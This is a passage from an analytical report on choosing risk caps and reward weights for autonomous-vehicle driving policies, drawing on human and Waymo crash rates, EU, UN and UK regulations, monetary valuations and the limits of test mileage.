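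After CounterPlay, the names of the settings no longer match their risk. The halfway setting has a higher score and fewer collisions than the normal one, so it is the better choice on both measures. With three training runs, the difference in collisions between normal and aggressive could be due to chance, but the difference between normal and halfway is larger than the spread between runs. A developer who retrains an adjustable policy therefore has to measure every setting again.

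Much of the improvement at the normal setting comes from driving more boldly. When Wei and colleagues trained the policy to imitate its own aggressive style at the normal setting, it scored 65.4 points, only slightly less than with CounterPlay, but caused at-fault collisions on 4.46% of trips. The search for safe retries mainly removed the extra collisions. These rates come from simulation and are far too high for a real road. Even 1.79% would mean an at-fault collision about every eight and a half minutes of driving in such scenes.

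### Who should choose the setting

A passenger who selects a bolder driving style saves time but passes part of the risk to people who gain nothing and never agreed to it. Those people may also suffer more. Li and Okhrin use a harm formula in which a pedestrian hit at 50 km/h is about nine times as likely to be seriously injured as the car's occupants. The collisions in the Tartu simulation also suggest that other people bear part of the risk, since the other driver's caution offered little protection.

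The argument for giving passengers a choice is that human drivers already decide, within the law, how fast to drive and which gaps to take. Li and colleagues warn that users will lose trust in a car that doesn't account for their sense of risk, and a passenger who finds the car too cautious may switch the system off and drive less safely. This is a good reason to let people adjust comfort, routes and following distance, but a weaker one to let them raise the risk to others, because a passenger can set the car to hurry for a whole journey with one tap and need not watch the people this endangers.

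A manufacturer could fix a limit on the risk to others and let the passenger adjust everything else. If the policy takes the cap as an input, the passenger could lower the cap but not raise it above the limit. If the policy takes the penalty weights as inputs, the manufacturer would have to measure the crash rate at each setting and offer only the settings that stay within the limit. Locking the collision weight would not be enough, because raising the weight on speed makes collisions count for less in comparison.

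The passenger's freedom to choose cautious driving may need a limit too. Distelzweig and colleagues tested five driving systems among simulated cars set to aggressive, normal and cautious styles. On the difficult scenes, all five scored lowest in cautious traffic. The system that did best in aggressive traffic scored 53 points there and 39 in cautious traffic, probably because hesitant cars blocked its way. Timid driving can therefore delay other people. It can also lead to collisions. In the study by Hu and colleagues, cars waiting at roundabouts were hit by others.

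Tesla's driver-assistance system already lets drivers choose between named driving profiles, though these may work quite differently from the methods above. In 2022, the company recalled almost 54,000 cars in the United States because some profiles let them roll slowly through all-way stops. The recall removed that behaviour, but drivers could still choose a profile. In October 2025, after Tesla introduced a faster profile called Mad Max, the US road safety regulator said it was seeking more information from the company.

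## Justifying the values by crash rates, law and money

A manufacturer that caps the risk to other people has to justify the cap with more than good training results. It could try comparing the cap with how often human drivers crash, citing a legal standard, or putting a price on harm.

### How often people crash

American police record about 6.7 million crashes a year over 3.2 trillion vehicle miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). That is 2.1 crashes per million miles, or one per 770,000 km. The death rate in 2022 was 1.34 per 100 million miles.

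The first figure counts a crash between two cars once. A cap limits how often one particular car crashes, so it should be compared with the rate at which each car is involved in a crash, which is higher because a two-car crash counts for both cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), compared this rate for human drivers and Waymo's driverless taxis in four US cities. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* reports 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles for people and 1.28 for Waymo.

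Waymo publishes its own comparison by crash severity, covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The table combines this comparison with the IIHS figures and the national death rate, and its last two columns convert the human rates.

| Event | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Kilometres per event, people | 5 km trips per event, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crash | 1.28 | 4.06 | 400,000 | 79,000 |
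| Crash with any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 430,000 | 85,000 |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 0.29 | 1.61 | 1 million | 200,000 |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 7.7 million | 1.5 million |
| Death | – | 0.013 | 120 million | 24 million |

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. They had about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. *Traffic Injury Prevention* published a peer-reviewed version of the comparison at 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises that paper and a study of insurance claims, which also found substantial reductions and does not rely on police reports.

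The size of the reduction depends on choices the researchers made. Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent. IIHS researchers judged which of the companies' 736 reports described a crash that an ordinary driver would have reported, and kept 22 percent of them. Their result for Waymo is based on 64 driverless crashes and ranges from 76 percent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

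Deaths are too rare to compare even at this scale. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused between three and four deaths over Waymo's whole distance.

### A cap that matches human drivers

At the human rate for police-reportable crashes, a car has one such crash in 79,000 trips of 5 km, which corresponds to a cap of 0.000013 crashes per trip. The caps in driving research are much looser. The next table assumes that each study's car meets its limit exactly and has no other kind of crash.

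| Study | Crashes allowed | Assumed exposure | Kilometres per crash | Multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, cap of 0.01 | 1 in 200 merges | One merge every 20 km | 4,000 | 100 |
| Schmidt and colleagues | 1 in 1,000 trips | Trips of 5 km | 5,000 | 80 |
| Bouton and colleagues | 1 in 10,000 turns | One such turn every 5 km | 50,000 | 8 |

These multiples are probably too high, because a simulator counts every contact. If only 22 percent of contacts were serious enough to report, as in the IIHS sample, the multiples would fall to about 22, 17 and 2. The loosest limit would still allow more than twenty times as many reportable crashes as human drivers have, and it covers only merging.

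Complete driving systems can be just as far from the human crash rate. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source system, in simulation and on a test track. It crashed about once every 330 miles, which they estimated was roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver, and it showed 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested.

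### Why the average driver is a weak standard

A human benchmark is easy to explain, but designers have to choose which drivers to compare against. In Waymo's figures, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A car with 4 per million miles would crash less often than human drivers in San Francisco but about twice as often as those in Phoenix. The benchmarks also exclude freeways, so they cannot justify a cap for merging onto one.

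The more serious objection is that the average includes people who should not have been driving. IIHS president David Harkey points out that human drivers can be impaired, drowsy or inattentive. Suppose such drivers cause half of all crashes but drive only a small share of the total distance. A car that matched the average would then crash about twice as often as a sober, attentive driver, who is the driver most passengers imagine it replacing.

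A crash rate also shows how many crashes happened, not how many anyone agreed to accept. If a driverless fleet already has 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles, a newcomer who sets a cap at the human rate of 4.06 is asking the public to accept about three times the risk. The human rate therefore works better as an upper limit on the cap than as a target.

### What the law requires

Of the four standards below, only the EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 has a numerical risk criterion. The regulation covers the approval of fully automated vehicles and requires manufacturers to define their own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for market introduction, but manufacturers may use other measures if they can show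 that these lead to no unreasonable risk.

| Standard | Requirement | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | No unreasonable risk, and no more risk than manual driving | 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, indicative |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | At least as good as a competent human driver | None in its central principle |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers | None |
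| Germany's 2017 ethics commission | Less harm than human driving, a "positive balance of risks" | None |

To turn the EU figure into a cap on crashes, a designer needs the ratio of crashes to deaths. In the US figures, there is one death per 157 police-recorded crashes. At that ratio, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour corresponds to one crash in 64,000 hours. A car that averages 30 km/h would cover 1.9 million km in that time, or 380,000 trips of 5 km. The resulting cap of 0.0000026 crashes per trip is about a fifth of the cap from the IIHS benchmark. However, the calculation mixes European and American data. It also assumes that a driverless car's crashes are as deadly as those of human drivers, and Waymo's figures make that assumption doubtful.

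A limit per hour also becomes stricter per kilometre as speed increases. The EU figure allows one death per 300 million km at 30 km/h but one per 900 million km at 90 km/h, so the faster car has to be three times as safe per kilometre.

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation on automated driving systems, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as No. 185. UN News (2026) reports that an automated vehicle must match or exceed a competent human driver, and that manufacturers must have audited safety management systems and keep monitoring their vehicles on the road. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the January draft described the human driver as "competent and careful".

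Small differences between these phrases can decide whether a car passes. Suppose that, compared with the average driver, careful and competent drivers crash half as often and an automated car crashes three quarters as often. The car reduces harm overall, so it has a positive balance of risks, but it fails the UK's test because careful and competent drivers are safer. The UK Act also requires that automated vehicles improve road safety across the country.

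Risk can also shift from one group to another even when the overall balance is positive. If human driving in a city kills 100 vehicle occupants and 20 cyclists, and automated driving would kill 40 of each, switching would reduce total deaths from 120 to 80 but double cyclist deaths. The EU regulation guards against this by requiring that risk not increase overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. That is a reason to set separate caps for different situations, even though a single cap wastes less time.

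According to *Risk Management Core* (2023), acceptance criteria such as deaths per year, severe accidents per year or a positive risk balance are hard to compare with the risk that remains in a particular car. If a company doubles its fleet, for example, each car must become twice as safe for the company to stay within the same limit on deaths per year.

### Legal limits on the weights

The EU regulation also restricts the component weights. When a risk to human life is unavoidable, the system may not weight people by personal characteristics or put the lives of people inside the vehicle above those of people outside. It must take the vulnerability of road users into account. A cost that covers only the car's occupants, like the selfish version in Li and Okhrin's experiments, would be hard to reconcile with these rules. Extra weight for pedestrians and cyclists would fit the rules much better.

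The regulation also contains figures that can be used to define a near-miss cost. Its rule for a car turning into a road with priority traffic is based on the assumptions that an approaching driver needs 1.5 seconds to react and should not have to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared. If the approaching car is 10 metres per second faster than the turning one, it closes 15 metres of the gap before its driver reacts and another 17 metres while slowing to the same speed. A designer who adopted these assumptions would count any gap below about 32 metres as a near miss in this case, and that threshold would be easier to defend than a round number of seconds.

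But because the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria, the law mostly leaves the choice of cap to the manufacturer and requires it to justify that choice. An approval authority then checks whether the justification is sound. The manufacturer remains responsible for safety throughout the vehicle's life, so approval does not prove that the cap was right.

### Maximum acceptable risk

Geisslinger and colleagues observe that traffic laws such as speed limits and following-distance rules already imply a judgement about how much risk is acceptable for the sake of traffic flow. They propose making that judgement explicit as a maximum acceptable risk, R_max, for each manoeuvre.

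Their planner sorts the possible paths into levels of validity and must choose from the highest level that contains any path. A path whose risk exceeds R_max falls to a lower level. In their example, a car comes up behind cyclists. The risk of overtaking exceeds R_max and the risk of staying behind does not, so the car stays behind. If every path exceeded R_max, the planner would still choose one from the lower level. The rule therefore avoids the problem with a strict limit in every state, which is that no policy can meet the limit once a collision has become hard to avoid.

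A limit on the risk of each manoeuvre does not fix the total risk. Suppose R_max is a 1 in 10 million chance of a serious injury. Human drivers have a crash causing serious injury or death about once every 7.7 million km, so a car that made 1.3 manoeuvres per kilometre at exactly R_max would match that rate. A car that rarely came near the limit would be far safer with the same R_max. To derive R_max from a crash rate, the designer has to know how often the car will reach the limit, which depends on the policy and the roads.

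A low R_max can also make a car over-conservative, because the car can nearly always stay behind or stop. If R_max were low enough, the car would follow the cyclists for as long as they stayed on its route. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the value open, saying that society should decide how much risk to accept in return for mobility.

### Weights in dollars

Knox and colleagues suggest stating that exchange openly by expressing every part of the reward in a currency. The reward for a trip would then be the expected change in net profit, summed over everyone the trip affects. Governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation used a value of statistical life of $11.6 million. This is the value of preventing one expected death, for example by removing a 1 in 100,000 risk for each of 100,000 people, valued at $116 per person.

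The calculation also requires a value for time. This report uses $20 per hour, a round figure for illustration. At that rate, one death is equivalent to 580,000 hours of delay, or about 66 years. There is one death per 157 police-recorded crashes, so the average cost per crash from deaths alone is $74,000, equivalent to 3,700 hours or 13 million seconds of delay.

At the invented junction, the 0.3 percent cap corresponded to a penalty weight of only 1,000 seconds per crash. With a weight of 13 million seconds, the best of the four policies is D, which never pulls out. That result is defensible because Policy A crashes on 0.1 percent of turns. At $74,000 per crash, each turn would cause $74 of expected harm to save the passenger less than a minute. The sensible conclusion is that none of the four policies is fit for a public road, and changing the weight would not make them fit.

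The best policy can change if crashes at the junction are mild. If an average crash causes $1,000 of damage and no injuries, the weight falls to 180,000 seconds. Policy D is still best if giving up is only as bad as a one-minute wait, but policy A is best if it is as bad as a ten-minute wait. A designer who bases the weight on money therefore needs a good estimate of crash severity, which can change the weight by a factor of 70 or more.

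Comparing the money values of safety and time also gives a rough test for over-conservatism. At the US death rate, the risk of death on the road costs about 10 cents per kilometre. Halving it is worth 5 cents per kilometre, the value of just under nine seconds of a passenger's time. On a 5 km trip, a driving style that halves the risk is worth up to about 43 seconds of delay to one passenger. Counting injuries would justify a longer delay, but five minutes would be hard to defend on these figures, however safe the driving style.

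An older example assigns weights in points. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) reproduces a table from a Google patent, in which a car is stuck behind a truck that hides the traffic light and considers moving to see past it. The table multiplies the size of each bad outcome by its probability:

| Outcome | Size | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
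| A vehicle in the left lane hits it from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |

The spoiled turn counts ten times as much as both crash risks together. Under these penalty sizes, one collision with an oncoming vehicle equals 400 spoiled turns. If each spoiled turn causes a two-minute delay, the collision equals about 13 hours of delay, compared with 3,700 hours for an average crash in the dollar calculation. The penalty sizes have no stated unit, so no one can check them.

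### Who gains the time and who bears the risk

Adding up time savings and risks in dollars assumes that one person's saved minute can compensate for another person's risk. But how much people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk is little evidence of whether a stranger has the right to impose that risk on them.

The sum can also produce strange behaviour. Suppose five cars wait behind the automated one, each with one person in it. Every second of hesitation now delays six people, so the weight on a crash falls to a sixth relative to the car's own delay. The car would accept six times as much risk to a pedestrian because there is a queue. If the value of time depends on the passenger, a car set to $200 an hour would likewise take ten times as much risk with other people as one set to $20. Knox and colleagues suggest that passengers could tell the car when it is especially important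 to reach their destination, but in a single monetary sum this would make the car take more risk with everyone outside it.

Some outcomes are hard to express in money. Knox and colleagues point out that breaking traffic law can lead to fines, lost time or prison, with no obvious conversion between them. A designer can also count the same cost twice, for example by including damage to the car in the collision penalty and subtracting repair bills from the reward as well.

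A fixed limit on the risk to others would answer the main objection here too. The car would then use dollar values only to trade its passengers' time against comfort, fuel and their own small risks.

### What crash-free driving can prove

A cap protects people only if the car meets it on the road. If a car crashes at a true rate of r per kilometre, the probability that it drives n km without a crash is exp(−rn). This falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3, so after n km without a crash, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 3/n. To show fewer than one crash per 800,000 km, the car must drive 2.4 million km without a crash. A single test car driving day and night at 30 km/h would take about nine years.

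| Limit to demonstrate | Distance needed without such an event |
|---|---|
| One police-reportable crash per 400,000 km | 1.2 million km |
| One crash per 800,000 km | 2.4 million km |
| One crash with a serious injury or death per 7.7 million km | 23 million km |
| One death per 120 million km | 360 million km |
| 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, at 30 km/h | 900 million km |

Waymo's driverless cars have driven about 437 million km in total. At 30 km/h, that distance would be too short to demonstrate the EU's indicative figure, even with no deaths.

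Safe cars can also fail the test. A car that is twice as safe as the 800,000 km limit requires has only a 22 percent chance of completing 2.4 million km without a crash, and one that is ten times as safe has a 74 percent chance. If the car crashes once, the tester needs 3.8 million km in total to reach the same confidence. After a change to the cap, a weight or the software, the developer can count the earlier kilometres only by showing that the change does not affect safety.

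Testing can rule out a poor policy much faster than it can confirm a good one, which takes a fleet. Autoware.Universe, for example, crashed so often that a few thousand kilometres would show it to be far below human standards.

GigaFlow drove 1.6 billion km in simulation, but that distance only bounds the crash rate in its simulator. If real pedestrians step out more suddenly than simulated ones, or rain blocks a sensor that always works in the simulator, the car can crash ten times as often on the road, and a longer simulation will not reveal it. Keswani and Bhattacharyya saw the cost of one policy rise eightfold when only the dataset changed. Measuring how much the crash rate differs between simulator and road requires driving on real roads.

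Under the EU regulation, manufacturers may use simulation, especially for scenarios that are difficult to stage, but they must show that the simulated results agree with physical tests. Simulation cannot replace the required physical tests.

### When caution causes harm

A cap on crashes does not count the harm a car causes by stopping. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights in parts of San Francisco. Waymo cars stopped at the dark junctions and held up traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation, and that a surge in these requests caused the delays.

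A rule that makes a car wait for advice is harmless when one car follows it on an ordinary day, but hundreds of cars following it in the same hour can block streets that fire engines and ambulances need. Training that simulates one car at a time never produces this situation, and averaging over trips hides it because the stalls all happen on one evening.

The reward in most driving experiments also leaves out the delay to other people. Suppose a car stops for five minutes with 20 vehicles behind it. At $20 per hour and one person per vehicle, the delay costs the people behind about $33, which equals the monetary value of the risk of death over 345 km of ordinary driving. A designer who counts only the passenger's five minutes leaves out 95 percent of the total cost of the delay.

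Hesitation may also cause crashes. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48 percent fewer front-to-rear injury crashes. The 88 front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of the fleet's remaining injury crashes. The published counts do not separate the cases in which another driver ran into the Waymo car, so it is unclear from them whether unexpected braking played a part. IIHS found a much larger reduction in rear-end collisions, 91 percent, but it studied an earlier period and defined a crash differently.

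Regulators have begun to treat excess caution as a fault. The EU's tests must confirm that a vehicle does not disrupt traffic, for example by blocking a lane with too many emergency stops, and that it cooperates reasonably when merging in dense traffic. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the UK proposed guidance in April 2026 for the UN regulation's rule against unreasonable disruption. The guidance clarifies that a car may use a ramp or wait at an unprotected turn even if other drivers must adjust their speed. A car that merges only when nobody else needs to slow down is therefore more cautious than the guidance asks.

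The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the EU limit of 1,500 vehicles per type per year for cars that park themselves. These cars must avoid all collisions with anything in or entering their path, which amounts to a cap of zero, and their design must avoid any negative effect on traffic flow. Both requirements are more realistic in a car park than on a highway ramp, because the regulation limits speed in car parks to 30 km/h and a car there can usually stop in time.
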